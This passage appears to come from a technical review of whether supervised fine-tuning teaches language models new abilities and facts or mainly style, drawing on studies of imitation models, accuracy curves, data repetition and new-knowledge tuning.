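| Feature of the responses | Untuned | 20 million tokens | 150 million tokens | Second ChatGPT response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A list wherever ChatGPT gives one | 13% | 50% | 81% | 83% |
| A summary paragraph wherever ChatGPT gives one | 2% | 40% | 48% | 55% |
| An authoritative tone | 57% | 99% | 98% | 98% |

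When asked how one reinforcement-learning method improves on another, the best imitation model copied ChatGPT's sequence of overview, list and summary, but its explanation was wrong throughout. A rater without training in the subject could easily miss the errors. The researchers had also removed programming prompts from the human comparison because crowd workers could not reliably check the answers, so the comparison left out a kind of question where correctness matters a great deal.

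The models had ChatGPT's tone by 20 million tokens, but their use of lists kept changing up to 150 million. Whether a few examples teach ChatGPT's style therefore depends on which part of the style a researcher measures.

Human ratings were high but soon stopped rising as the imitation data grew, because the models had already learned what the raters noticed. Benchmark accuracy also stayed flat, at a low level, because broad imitation added little of what the tests required. A larger base model raised both ratings and accuracy.

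Gudibande and colleagues conclude that a model's capabilities come mainly from pre-training and that fine-tuning helps the model extract what it knows, which agrees with the superficial alignment hypothesis. But their results weaken the evidence from LIMA, because they show that crowd workers can rate a model as highly as a much more capable one.

### Accuracy scores depend on format too

Style still affects the score when a count of correct answers replaces judges. Gan, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *How Output Format Confounds Data Quality and Capability in Instruction Tuning*, tested models on GSM8K with two limits on response length. The table gives the percentage of correct answers for Qwen3.5-9B.

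| Limit on the response | Untuned | Tuned | Apparent effect of tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 192 tokens | 1.0 | 14.0 | +13.0 |
| 768 tokens | 24.0 | 14.5 | −9.5 |

The limit on response length hardly affected the tuned model, which answered briefly, but the short limit cut off the untuned model's longer reasoning before it reached an answer. For the 4-billion-parameter version, the longer limit raised the untuned model's score from 19.5 to 78.0, while the tuned model's score stayed at 19.5. An experimenter who used only the short limit would have concluded that tuning improved the larger model's mathematical ability, when tuning had mostly made the model stop early.

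This is also a reason to be cautious about Raghavendra and colleagues' 14.7%. In Xia and colleagues' tests, which used a different set-up, the same base model scored 55 on grade-school mathematics before any tuning. Both tuned models in the GSM8K comparison scored lower. The 32-point difference between them may therefore reflect how well each set of examples brought out an existing ability more than how much mathematics each set taught.

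Gan and colleagues also tuned copies of a model on the same content, each in one of four answer formats, such as plain text or a JSON field. On RTE, which asks whether one sentence follows from another, training with a plain text answer raised accuracy in that format by 41 to 46 points and hardly changed it in the other three. They interpret this as a skill tied to the format in which the model learned it. It could also mean that the model had learned little beyond the format, or that it already did well in the others. Such cases made up two to seven of the 24 combinations of task and format in each of four model set-ups. Gan and colleagues recommend testing tuned models in unfamiliar formats and giving every model enough room to finish its answer.

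### One set of models, many tests

The largest comparison is *Massive Supervised Fine-tuning Experiments* (Harada, Yamauchi and colleagues, 2025), which trained 1,070 models from 12 base models and ten tuning sets and tested them on 12 benchmarks, most with known answers. With 1,000 examples from each set, LIMA's data brought no substantial gains over data from Alpaca or UltraChat, a set of synthetic conversations. In Zhou and colleagues' human comparison, however, LIMA had beaten a model tuned on all 52,000 Alpaca examples. The choice of benchmark also matters, since the factual-question part of FLAN's data lowered most scores but improved results on Natural Questions.

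Harada and colleagues also compared tuning on 1,000 examples with tuning on 20,000 for three of the base models. They mapped the models by the probabilities each assigns to text, and the larger sets shifted the models' positions only slightly. A small change in a model's probabilities can still turn a wrong answer into a right one, so this apparent saturation may not extend to accuracy.

### Was the hypothesis only about style?

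Defenders of the hypothesis can reply that mathematics tests measure the wrong thing. Zhou and colleagues describe alignment as learning a style or format for interacting with users, and a preference test measures exactly that. *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs* supports them by comparing base models with their tuned versions. The two behave almost identically at most token positions, and most of the differences involve stylistic tokens.

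Vergara-Browne and colleagues defend the hypothesis more formally. They define a task as a set of possible inputs and outputs, the probability of each input, and a rule for scoring the outputs. On this definition, answering GSM8K questions in a way that pleases a judge and answering them correctly are different tasks, so the hypothesis can hold for one and fail for the other.

Zhou and colleagues' definition also says that a model's "capabilities" come almost entirely from pre-training, which is a problem for the style defence. Solving a sum is a capability in any ordinary sense, and a score that barely changes when sums are wrong cannot test where that capability came from. Counting tokens has a similar weakness, because most of the tokens counted do not decide whether an answer is right. In the problem about Natalia's clips, changing 72 to 74 alters a tiny part of the response but makes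 it wrong.

Style and capability are also hard to separate when the required style is to reason in steps. Raghavendra, Kang and Ritter (2025), in *Balancing the Budget*, checked 50 GSM8K responses by hand for a correct answer, any stepwise reasoning, and the exact format they wanted. A base model tuned on 10,000 preference pairs alone showed some stepwise reasoning, but it did not learn the exact format and its accuracy barely improved. When they spent a tenth of the same budget on supervised examples first, the model learned the format and its accuracy rose substantially. Writing out the steps may have let the model use arithmetic ability it already had, in which case learning a format improved its accuracy.

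In *Disentangling Post training performance from data*, a later summary of both papers, Raghavendra gives an account that is compatible with both sides. A little supervised tuning teaches a model to reason in several steps, though not always correctly, while further tuning brings smaller gains and needs a lot of data. Determining whether those later gains are new ability or better use of an existing one requires measuring accuracy after the output format has stopped changing, which a preference score cannot do.

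## Accuracy curves on mathematics, multi-hop questions and code

GPT-4o's preferences were misleading on mathematics, so Raghavendra and colleagues base their main case against the hypothesis on how many answers were correct. They tuned base models on increasingly large sets of examples, one task at a time, to see whether accuracy would soon level off.

| Ability | Tuning data | Examples available | Test |
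|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | GSM8K training problems | 7,500 | GSM8K test problems |
| Multi-hop questions | SubQA | 2,700 | 100 other SubQA questions |
| Programming | StarCoder Self-Align | 10,000 | HumanEval+ |
| Following instructions | Conifer | 5,000 | IFEval |
| Following instructions | Dolly | 15,000 | IFEval |

HumanEval+ runs the model's programs against a large set of tests, and IFEval uses instructions that a program can verify, such as a length limit. Raghavendra and colleagues used base models from the Llama 2, Llama 3 and Mistral families because the chat versions had probably already been trained on these tasks. They tuned the smallest model in each family, with 7 or 8 billion parameters, on 100, 500, 1,000, 5,000 and 10,000 examples, as far as the data allowed, and also tested it untuned. They repeated some experiments with larger Llama models, but cost limited the number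 of runs at 70 billion parameters. Every run made three passes over its data and updated all the parameters. The test prompts contained no worked examples.

### The power law

None of the curves went flat. Raghavendra and colleagues fitted each one with the formula

*P* = *a* · *D*^(1/*b*),

where *P* is the score in per cent and *D* is the number of tuning examples. The constant *a* is the score the formula gives for a single example. The constant *b* describes how slowly the score grows, since doubling the score takes 2^*b* times as much data. The table gives some of their coefficients, with the scores that follow from them.

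| Task and model | *a* | *b* | Score at 100 examples | Score at 1,000 | Doubling the data multiplies the score by |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, Llama 3 8B | 19.47 | 7.66 | 35.5 | 48.0 | 1.09 |
| Mathematics, Mistral 7B | 8.14 | 4.97 | 20.6 | 32.7 | 1.15 |
| Mathematics, Llama 2 7B | 4.21 | 5.47 | 9.8 | 14.9 | 1.14 |
| Multi-hop questions, Llama 3 8B | 11.54 | 7.77 | 20.9 | 28.1 | 1.09 |
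| Programming, Llama 3 8B | 27.14 | 23.43 | 33.0 | 36.4 | 1.03 |
| Programming, Llama 2 7B | 3.95 | 7.11 | 7.5 | 10.4 | 1.10 |
| Instructions (Conifer), Llama 3 8B | 31.06 | 11.90 | 45.7 | 55.5 | 1.06 |
| Instructions (Dolly), Llama 3 8B | 30.94 | 21.12 | 38.5 | 42.9 | 1.03 |

For Llama 3 8B on mathematics, the formula 19.47 × n^(1/7.66), where n is the number of examples, gives an accuracy of about 36% for 100 examples, 48% for 1,000 and 62% for all 7,500. The measured score at 1,000 examples was 46.5%, close to the formula's result. The model has not reached its limit at 100 examples, which is direct evidence against the claim that a few examples are enough for this task.

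Doubling the same model's programming score would take about 11 million times as much data, compared with about 200 times as much for its mathematics score. But *b* measures relative growth, so any gain from a low starting score looks steep. Going from 100 to 1,000 programming examples raises Llama 2's score by 2.9 points and Llama 3's by 3.4, although Llama 2's *b* is far smaller.

The value of *b* depends on the tuning examples as well as the ability being tested. The two rows for following instructions use the same model and the same test, yet the score grows about twice as fast with Conifer's examples as with Dolly's. Conifer's prompts contain many constraints like those in IFEval, while a typical Dolly prompt asks how to start running. A flat curve may therefore mean only that the examples do not resemble the test.

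### Which errors went away

To find out what the extra examples had improved, Raghavendra and colleagues collected the wrong answers that Llama 3 8B and 70B gave before tuning and after tuning on 100 examples, 1,000 examples and the full set. GPT-4o checked each one for errors in format and reasoning, and in mathematics also for errors in arithmetic. It made each check separately, so one answer could be marked with several kinds of error.

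Format errors had levelled off by 100 examples, as the hypothesis would predict, while errors of reasoning and arithmetic kept falling. For the 8-billion-parameter model, the total number of mistakes correlated more closely with the number of reasoning errors (*r*² of 0.98 in mathematics and 0.99 in multi-hop questions) than with the number of format errors (0.93 and 0.83). Raghavendra and colleagues conclude that a model does not learn all its capabilities in pre-training. They add that tuning may instead help it apply its reasoning effectively, which a defender of the hypothesis could accept.

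The correlations are weaker evidence than they look because each is based on only four stages of tuning. GPT-4o also judged only wrong answers, and the prompt for checking mathematical reasoning included the fact that the answer was wrong. With that information, GPT-4o will probably find a reasoning error in most of them, so the number of reasoning errors will have to fall whenever the total number of wrong answers does. The count of format errors is more useful because it stopped falling while the total kept falling, so learning to add the hash marks cannot by itself account for the gains after 100 examples.

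A later experiment with code points to the opposite conclusion about which errors tuning fixes. *An Execution-Verified Multi-Language Benchmark for Code Semantic Reasoning* (2026) describes tuning three coding models on 8,454 programs to trace what a program does and list which functions call which. On F1, which penalises both missed and invented items, the smallest model (1.5 billion parameters) scored 65.1, the largest (32 billion) scored 71.2, and the best untuned model, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 72.9. The smaller models gained more from tuning. The paper's explanation is that most of their errors were bookkeeping mismatches, which tuning corrected. The larger models' remaining errors were mostly reasoning failures, which the paper argues 8,454 programs cannot fix. However, these models had already been through post-training, and the comparison uses only one amount of data.

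### Where the formula fails

The power law has no upper limit, so it eventually predicts accuracies above 100%. For Llama 3 8B on mathematics, it passes 100% at about 280,000 examples, which is far beyond the data and might not matter. For Llama 3 70B, with an *a* of 32.07 and a *b* of 9.07, it passes 100% at about 30,000, only four times the size of the GSM8K training set. The real curve must flatten before then, so the formula cannot be used to find where accuracy saturates.

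The formula also gives a score of zero for zero examples, whatever the base model can do, so any ability the model had before tuning is absorbed into *a* and *b*. This is a serious drawback in a test of where an ability came from, because the hypothesis concerns the untuned model's score.

Between 100 and 7,500 examples, other formulas would fit about as well as the power law. A curve drawn through the fitted scores at those two sizes that adds the same number of points with every doubling gives 49.9% at 1,000 examples, compared with 48.0% for the power law. The GSM8K test has about 1,300 problems, so a measured score near 50% has a standard error of 1.4 points from chance alone, which makes the two curves hard to tell apart. Raghavendra and colleagues also publish two sets of coefficients for some of the same models. For Llama 3 8B on mathematics, the set not used here has an *a* of 18.18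 and a *b* of 7.28, which changes the scores in this range by about a point.

The multi-hop curve is the least certain. With 100 test questions and a score near 30%, the standard error is 4.6 points, which is larger than the 3.8-point rise in the fitted score between 1,000 examples and the full 2,700. The measured score at 1,000 examples was 36%, eight points above the fitted score. The training data may also contain mistakes. In the paper's sample question about *Kiss and Tell*, the correct answer is that Shirley Temple was chief of protocol, but the training response has "chief of staff".

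### What the untuned models could already do

Raghavendra and colleagues left worked examples out of the test prompts so that any improvement would come from tuning. This also puts the base model at a disadvantage, because it has no example of how to lay out its answer. Other teams have tested the same base models with a few solved problems in the prompt. Alibaba's *Qwen2 Technical Report* (2024) gives Llama 3 8B a score of 56.0 on GSM8K with five solved problems.

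According to the power law, tuning takes about 3,300 examples to reach that score. About three-quarters of the rise between 100 and 7,500 examples is below what the model could score with five examples in its prompt and no change to its weights. Most of the curve may show the model recovering an ability that did not show in the test. Mistral 7B fits this reading even better, because its fitted score with all 7,500 examples is 49.0, below its published five-example score of 52.2.

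Llama 3's flat programming curve fits the same explanation. A HumanEval prompt is the opening of a program, which a base model can continue without tuning, so there is less for tuning to uncover. The Qwen2 report gives the untuned Llama 3 8B a score of 33.5 on the original HumanEval with no examples in the prompt. After 100 tuning examples, the fitted score on the version with stricter checks is 33.0.

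The last six points of the mathematics curve, from 56 to 62, could still reflect new ability. But published scores for the same model can differ by nearly as much. Llama 3 70B scores 83.0 on GSM8K in the Qwen2 report and 77.6 in the *Qwen2.5 Technical Report* (2024). The first used five solved problems in the prompt, and the second used four. A fair measurement would give the base model solved problems and test it under the same settings as the tuned model.

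Even so, if tuning needs thousands of examples to match what five can do in a prompt, then a small tuning set does not bring out everything that tuning can. This counts against the claim that a few examples are enough, but much less against the claim that the ability came from pre-training.

Repeating the experiment on newer base models could produce a steep curve or a nearly flat one, depending on the model. The *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025) gives GSM8K scores of 85.4 for the base version of Qwen2.5 7B and 87.8 for the base version of Qwen3 4B, which has half as many parameters as Llama 3 8B. Both scores are far above the top of Llama 3 8B's curve, leaving little room for tuning to raise them. Gemma 3 4B, a Google model similar in size to Qwen3 4B, scores only 44.0.

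### Weaker models gain more than a prompt can explain

Yuan, Yuan and colleagues (2023) included the comparison with prompting in an earlier study, *Scaling Relationship on Learning Mathematical Reasoning with Large Language Models*. They tuned seven LLaMA and Llama 2 models on amounts of data ranging from 1/32 of a set of about 7,400 GSM8K problems to the full set. They found that accuracy rises by a roughly constant number of points each time the data double, and that better base models gain less from each doubling.

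The original LLaMA 7B scored 11.0 with eight solved problems in its prompt and 35.9 after tuning on the full set. Taking the most common of 100 sampled answers raised the untuned model's score only to 18.1. Since tuning raised the score well above what prompting and voting achieved, LLaMA 7B is more likely than Llama 3 8B to have learned something new. However, the untuned model may have been able to solve more problems than voting showed, because a correct answer can appear among 100 samples without being the most common.

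Yuan and colleagues then had each tuned model solve every training problem 100 times and kept the correct solutions that used different calculations. Adding these to the tuning set raised LLaMA 7B's score from 35.9 to 41.7. The solutions came from the model itself, so they contained only methods it could already produce. A score that rises with the amount of data can therefore reflect more reliable use of existing methods. When several models supplied solutions to the same questions, LLaMA 7B reached 49.3.

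### More data or more training

Training on a larger set usually also means more updates. In the mathematics runs of Raghavendra and colleagues, the batch size (the number of examples per update) was 2 for the set of 100, 8 for the set of 1,000 and 16 for the full set. Three passes therefore made about 150, 375 and 1,400 updates. From the smallest set to the full one, the data grew 75-fold and the updates about ninefold, so increasing the batch size reduced the difference in updates but did not remove it. Raghavendra and colleagues mention that batch size had a big effect on the smaller sets.

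Yuan and colleagues trained on every set for three passes. In a second version of the experiment, they trained on the smaller sets for more passes to keep the number of updates roughly equal across sets. The table gives accuracy on GSM8K.

| Share of the training set | LLaMA 7B, three passes | LLaMA 7B, equal updates | Llama 2 70B, three passes | Llama 2 70B, equal updates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
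| 1/32 | 7.8 | 9.5 | 15.8 | 27.4 |
| 1/8 | 16.5 | 17.9 | 57.8 | 38.9 |
| 1/2 | 30.9 | 29.0 | 61.0 | 57.5 |
| All | 35.9 | 35.9 | 63.2 | 63.2 |

For the small model, the curves for three passes and for equal updates are almost the same, so extra updates do not explain its gains. For the large model, the curves support different conclusions. With three passes, an eighth of the data (about 925 problems) brings it within six points of its final score. That looks like early saturation, and its score of 56.8 with eight solved problems in the prompt suggests that it had the ability before tuning. With equal updates, it scores 38.9 after going through the same 925 problems 24 times, apparently because the repetition damaged an ability it already had. That low score makes the model seem to need thousands more problems.

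Results from very small training sets can be misleading in the other direction. With a batch size of 128, three passes over 1/32 of the data give the model only five or six updates. LLaMA 13B scored 0.0 after that training, while the untuned model scored 17.8 with solved problems in its prompt.

#### Repeating a few long solutions

Kopiczko, Vaze and colleagues (2026) found that tuning on more data can even lower the score when the number of updates is fixed. In *Data Repetition Beats Data Scaling in Long-CoT Supervised Fine-Tuning*, they tuned base models on reasoning traces, the long written-out solutions that reasoning models produce. They tested the models on two years of AIME, a mathematics competition, and on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. With 51,200 updates of one example each, Olmo 3 7B averaged 17% after a single pass over 51,200 examples and 39% after 32 passes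 over 1,600. They chose the learning rate to suit the single pass, which makes the gap more striking.

The curve rises or falls depending on what the researchers hold fixed. In a second experiment, Olmo 3 learned from mathematics solutions written by a larger reasoning model.

| Examples | Passes | Updates | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 400 | 16 | 6,400 | 26.1 |
| 1,600 | 16 | 25,600 | 35.5 |
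| 1,600 | 4 | 6,400 | 22.1 |
| 6,400 | 4 | 25,600 | 24.1 |

At 16 passes, four times the data adds nine points. At 25,600 updates, going from 1,600 examples to 6,400 costs eleven.

Much of the difference in the main experiment comes from whether the model finishes its responses. After one pass over the large set, Olmo 3 finished only 24% of its responses within the 30,000-token limit, compared with about 89% after 32 passes over a smaller set. An unfinished response scores zero, so the single-pass model must have been right in roughly 70% of the answers it completed, compared with about 44% for the 32-pass model. The single-pass model probably finished mainly the easier questions, so its higher accuracy on completed answers does not show better reasoning.

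Kopiczko and colleagues suggest that repetition brings out latent abilities rather than teaching new skills, although they leave the mechanism open. Their result also complicates the claim that models learn format from very few examples. Stopping after the answer is part of format, and one pass over 51,200 different examples did not teach it reliably. A few hundred examples can teach it if training repeats them often enough, so the number of examples alone is a poor measure of how much training a behavior needs.

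Repetition stops helping after a point, which may explain why it hurt Llama 2 70B. Kopiczko and colleagues found that accuracy stopped rising once a model had memorised its training responses. Qwen3 4B's accuracy then fell from 29.1 at 8 passes to 12.4 at 128. GSM8K solutions are a few lines long, and a model as large as Llama 2 70B could well have memorised 925 of them long before its 24th pass.

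### Do larger models gain more from extra data?

Raghavendra and colleagues report that larger models learn better from additional data, the opposite of what Yuan and colleagues found. Both teams tuned Llama 2 on GSM8K, so their results are directly comparable. In the table, the figures for Raghavendra and colleagues come from their fitted curves.

| Llama 2 model | Full-set score, Yuan and colleagues | Full-set score, Raghavendra and colleagues | Gain from the last doubling, Yuan and colleagues | Gain from the last doubling, Raghavendra and colleagues |
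|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B | 41.6 | 21.2 | 7.0 | 2.3 |
| 13B | 50.0 | 36.2 | 4.7 | 3.3 |
| 70B | 63.2 | 81.5 | 2.2 | 7.8 |

The gains run in opposite directions, and the scores differ by up to 20 points for the same base model and nearly the same training problems. The teams used different learning rates, batch sizes and solution layouts. To generate answers, Yuan and colleagues always took the most probable next token, while Raghavendra and colleagues sampled with some randomness and a penalty on repeated tokens. The penalty could hurt arithmetic, because solutions have to repeat numbers. That might explain the smaller models' low scores, but not the high score at 70 billion parameters. The fitted curve may be wrong at that size, where there were few runs.

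Neither study therefore establishes how model size changes the value of extra tuning data. In both, better base models remain more accurate after tuning. Yuan and colleagues found that accuracy after tuning follows the base model's pre-training loss (its error in predicting text) more closely than its number of parameters. This fits the hypothesis's emphasis on pre-training, although their data curves are evidence against its claim that a few tuning examples are enough.

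### General chat, mathematics and code side by side

These curves might differ in shape because the studies used different methods. Dong, Yuan and colleagues (2023) compared three abilities in one set-up in *How Abilities in Large Language Models are Affected by Supervised Fine-tuning Data Composition*. They tuned LLaMA models with 7, 13 and 33 billion parameters on three datasets, using amounts that ranged from 1/256 of each dataset to all of it. The datasets were an enlarged GSM8K, the programming set Code Alpaca, and ShareGPT, which contains about 86,000 ChatGPT conversations.

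Dong and colleagues measured general ability with MT-Bench and found that it appeared by about 1,000 conversations, then improved only slowly. Performance on mathematics kept improving as the data grew. Performance on code rose steadily only at 33 billion parameters and was irregular for the two smaller models, although the paper's abstract describes it as improving consistently. They suspect that the smaller models transfer little from Code Alpaca to the HumanEval test because the tasks are too different.

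This pattern could support the hypothesis for chat and limit it for mathematics. It could also come from how the tests are scored, since GPT-4 marks the MT-Bench responses, while the other two tests are scored by checking answers. LLaMA 7B's score of 11.1 on GSM8K after training on all of ShareGPT favours the knowledge claim, because it is practically the same as the 11.0 the untuned model scored with solved problems in its prompt. Tuning on the enlarged GSM8K raised the score to 49.1.

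Dong and colleagues found that with small amounts of data, models tuned on a mix of all three sources generally did better on each ability than models tuned on a single source. With the full amounts, the mixed models often did worse, and LLaMA 7B's programming score fell from 18.4 to 14.6. This is a reason for caution about any curve that comes from tuning on one task at a time, as in the experiments of Raghavendra and colleagues, because an assistant has to learn many tasks together.

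### Laws with a floor

Another way to describe the effect of tuning data is to measure the loss on reference answers and to allow for a level below which it cannot fall. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *When Scaling Meets LLM Finetuning*, a study from Google, used the formula

*L* = *A* / *D*^β + *E*,

where *L* is the loss, *D* the number of tuning examples and *E* the floor. They tuned models with 1 to 16 billion parameters for translation and summarisation on as many as 25 million examples. Each result is an average over three runs with different random subsets, and they kept some results aside to test the formula's predictions. These are better controls than most accuracy curves have.

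For English-to-German translation, β was 0.15 when tuning changed all the parameters, so doubling the data removed about 10% of the loss above the floor. Doubling the model's size removed about 30%. When tuning changed only a small set of added parameters, β fell to 0.08 or lower. The measured benefit of the same examples can therefore depend on how much of the model is tuned.

A floor would in principle define saturation exactly, but the fits do not determine it reliably. On the summarisation task, the fitted floor, *E*, was 0.98 when tuning changed all the parameters and 0.0005 when it changed only a learned prefix to the prompt. Both curves fit the data, but they imply very different amounts of room for improvement. Zhang and colleagues also caution that their law may not apply to other kinds of task. In addition, a falling loss does not guarantee more correct answers.

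*Data Mixing Optimization for Supervised Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* (2025) extends this kind of formula to mixed data, with separate constants for each subject. Its curves fall quickly and then level off, which the paper presents as consistent with both LIMA's success and the continuing gains that Raghavendra and colleagues found. Whether a small set is "enough" then depends on how close to the curve's floor a model has to get. Vergara-Browne and colleagues reject saturation as a test of the hypothesis for much the same reason.

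## New facts in the tuning data

New facts can help show whether a model learned something during tuning or already knew it. If an event happened after the model's pre-training data ended, a correct answer about it has to come from later training, the prompt or a guess. Rising accuracy in mathematics is harder to interpret, because tuning could be teaching a new ability or bringing out one the model already had.

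A model can store a fact in its weights, recall it in answer to a question, and reason with it by combining it with other facts. For example, a model might complete a sentence saying that "Flowers" by Miley Cyrus was Spotify's most streamed song of 2023, yet fail to name her when asked who sang that year's most streamed song. Or it might name her but fail when asked who the father of that song's singer is. Most tests measure recall, even though the knowledge claim is about storage.

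### A hundred news events

The song comes from Facts100, a set of 100 news events compiled by Raghavendra and colleagues. The events all happened after March 2023, when Llama 3 8B's pre-training data ended. Each event has a direct question and a multi-hop question, like the two about Miley Cyrus. The researchers compared the base model with a copy they had first tuned on multi-hop questions about older facts. They either tuned each model on the events or put the relevant event in the prompt. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

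| | Base model, direct | Base model, multi-hop | Multi-hop-tuned model, direct | Multi-hop-tuned model, multi-hop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No new facts | 8 | 12 | 32 | 27 |
| Tuned on the events | 65 | 37 | 81 | 55 |
| Event in the prompt | 49 | 34 | 86 | 71 |

The base model's score on direct questions rose from 8 to 65, partly through memorisation, because the tuning prompts were the same direct questions. A model could answer them by linking one string of words to another. When the researchers trained the base model on the events without the questions, it scored only 35 on the direct questions and 16 on the multi-hop ones. The multi-hop questions were not in the tuning data, so they are the better test of what the model learned.

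Raghavendra and colleagues conclude that tuning for reasoning helps a model learn new knowledge. The first row of the table weakens this conclusion. Before seeing any of the events, the multi-hop-tuned model already led by 24 points on direct questions and 15 on multi-hop ones. After both models were tuned on the events, it led by 16 and 18. With only 100 questions of each kind, those changes could easily be chance, so the events seem to have added about as much to one model as to the other. The multi-hop-tuned model's early score of 32 also suggests that some answers were easy to guess or that some events were not entirely new to it.

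The earlier tuning made more difference when the prompt included the event, giving a lead of 37 points on both kinds of question. Even with the necessary information in the prompt, the base model answered only 49 of the direct questions correctly, so its problem there was using that information.

### Known and unknown facts

Ordinary tuning sets mix facts the model already has with facts it lacks. Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024) separated the two in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?* They asked PaLM 2-S, a Google base model, short questions such as where a person was born. They put each question in ten different prompts, each with four solved examples. For each prompt, they collected the model's most probable answer and 16 randomly sampled answers. They classed a fact as unknown if none of the 170 answers was correct.

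They divided the known facts into three groups. A fact was "highly known" if the model's most probable answer was correct with all ten prompts, "maybe known" if it was correct with only some of them, and "weakly known" if it was never correct but at least one randomly sampled answer was. The method seems to have misclassified few facts as unknown, since no tuned model in their main comparison correctly answered more than 3.2% of the unknown test questions.

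The researchers fixed the tuning set at 6,142 examples and varied the share of unknown facts from none to all. The test questions concerned different people, places and works, so the tuning data did not supply their answers. Accuracy on a separate development set peaked after five to ten passes, when the model had learned most of the known examples but only a small fraction of the unknown ones. It had learned all of them by 50 passes. Some delay is unsurprising, because a model must change more to produce an answer it considers unlikely. New facts are therefore harder to store, but their slow learning does not show that tuning cannot store them.

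The next table shows what happened to other facts when each tuning set contained only one category. "Early stop" means the pass with the best development score.

| Facts in the tuning set | All test questions, early stop | All test questions, 50 passes | Highly known questions, early stop | Highly known questions, 50 passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highly known | 40.5 | 40.0 | 98.7 | 98.4 |
| Maybe known | 43.6 | 43.2 | 98.4 | 97.5 |
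| Weakly known | 39.2 | 35.4 | 95.0 | 73.5 |
| Unknown | 37.5 | 25.8 | 95.6 | 55.8 |

After 50 passes over unknown facts, the model got 44% of the highly known questions wrong. With mixed sets, errors rose roughly in line with the number of unknown examples the model had learned. Removing the unknown examples made almost no difference at the early stop but helped a lot after 50 passes. Learning these examples therefore caused harm beyond the effect of having fewer known ones. Replacing their answers with "I don't know" also helped. When half the set was unknown, the model's accuracy on the questions it answered stayed at 61.8% from the early stop to the fiftieth pass, although it answered only 59% of all questions at the early stop and 56% at the fiftieth pass.

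The early-stop results fit the style claim well. A model tuned only on facts it did not know still answered 95.6% of the highly known questions correctly, so it had learned how to answer from the examples while absorbing little of their content. But Gekhman and colleagues argue that tuning teaches more than style, because the choice of examples affected how well the model used its knowledge. Tuning on maybe-known facts instead of highly known ones raised accuracy on maybe-known questions from 60.1% to 69.9%. The base model could already answer those questions some of the time, so the gain reflects better recall rather than new knowledge.

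#### Why old facts suffer

Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026), in *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, repeated the experiment on open models with 8,000 known and 8,000 unknown facts. In Qwen 2.5 1.5B, accuracy on known facts outside the tuning set peaked at 93% within two passes through the data, then fell by about 15 points as the model learned the unknown facts. Accuracy did not fall when the tuning set contained only known facts.

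They then updated only the attention layers, which move information between tokens. The model learned 1% of the unknown facts but answered 93.1% of the known questions outside the tuning set. Learning to answer questions can therefore be separated from storing new answers, at least in this set-up, as we would expect from the hypothesis. On 15,000 ordinary Alpaca examples, attention-only tuning raised the model's AlpacaEval score from 38.8% to 47.2%, which was most of the gain from full tuning (50.5%).

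Learning new facts doesn't have to damage a model's knowledge of old ones, either. Kaplan and colleagues penalized the model during tuning when its answer probabilities drifted from those of an earlier copy. This cut the drop in its score on known facts to about two points, and the model still learned nearly as many new facts.

Gekhman and colleagues had suggested that learning unknown facts teaches a model to guess. Kaplan and colleagues tested this with invented places, each assigned to a real country. Some places had realistic names, such as "Bergadena" (from Bergamo and Pasadena), and others had random identifiers. A general habit of guessing should harm old facts equally in both cases. With a million new facts, however, accuracy on known facts fell by 39 points for the realistic names and by no more than four for the identifiers. The more likely cause is interference between similar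 entries in the model's memory. But this test used only one kind of fact, and Gekhman and colleagues also found some harm to kinds of question that were absent from the tuning data.

The model learned all the invented facts, even when there were a million of them. Its storage capacity was evidently not the limit, though the test again used facts from the tuning set.

### Correct answers that conflict with the model

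Ren, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *Learning or Self-aligning?*, tested whether correct tuning data could be worse than incorrect data. They recorded each base model's answers to multiple-choice questions in medicine, history, engineering and law, then made three tuning sets of equal size. The first paired questions the model got right with the correct answers. The second paired questions it got wrong with the correct answers. The third used the same questions as the second, but with the model's own wrong answers. All three also included general instruction data.

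Tuning on the wrong answers produced better models than tuning on the correct ones. Averaged over four base models and four subjects, the advantage was 5.3 points on new questions from the same source, 9.8 on MMLU questions in the same subject and 7.0 on MMLU questions in other subjects. Tuning on questions the model already got right worked even better.

Ren and colleagues conclude that tuning mainly connects instructions with knowledge the model already has. But part of the effect may simply come from the model learning to avoid its own first choice when every correct answer differs from it. That would make the model worse on any subject. Mistral 7B, for instance, scored only 29% on MMLU history after tuning on the conflicting answers, close to the 25% expected from guessing among four options.

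Two further results show that the conflict matters more than the presence of difficult questions. Adding the knowledge needed for each question, as written out by GPT-3.5, to the training prompt raised average accuracy from 35.6% to 42.8%. The model could then learn to answer from the prompt without storing the fact. Mixing correct conflicting answers with the model's own wrong answers also often worked better than using either alone, so training data that fully agrees with the model is not the best choice.

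### How much text a fact needs

These experiments mostly present each fact in one form. Zhao, Awasthi and Haghtalab (2025), in *From Style to Facts*, show that this can work poorly. After they tuned Gemini 1.5 Pro on 259 Wikipedia articles about events in 2024, for 40 passes, it answered only 11% of questions about them. When they tuned it to write in ten tones, a judge matched the responses to the right tones 96.3% of the time.

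The two tasks differ in other ways, so the result is weaker support than it seems for the idea that tuning teaches style and not knowledge. The model has to learn only one tone, while the articles contain hundreds of facts, many of them numbers, and only the tone examples resemble the test. In a larger set of experiments, Zhao and colleagues gave the model about 10,000 characters of training text per fact. Question-and-answer pairs worked much better than articles, even when the test was to fill a gap in an article. Facts about a character the model had to play were no easier to learn than facts about the world. Accuracy fell as the number of facts rose from 20 to 4,000, although the amount of text per fact stayed the same.

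Estimates of how much rewriting is enough vary widely. In *Knowledge-Instruct* (2025), accuracy on facts about companies began to level off at around three paraphrases per fact. *Why Pretraining Fails to Share Cross-Lingual Knowledge* (2026) uses 200 to 300 documents of about 20 tokens each for every invented entity in each language. It cites an earlier finding that five rewordings were enough, but uses more to imitate natural text.

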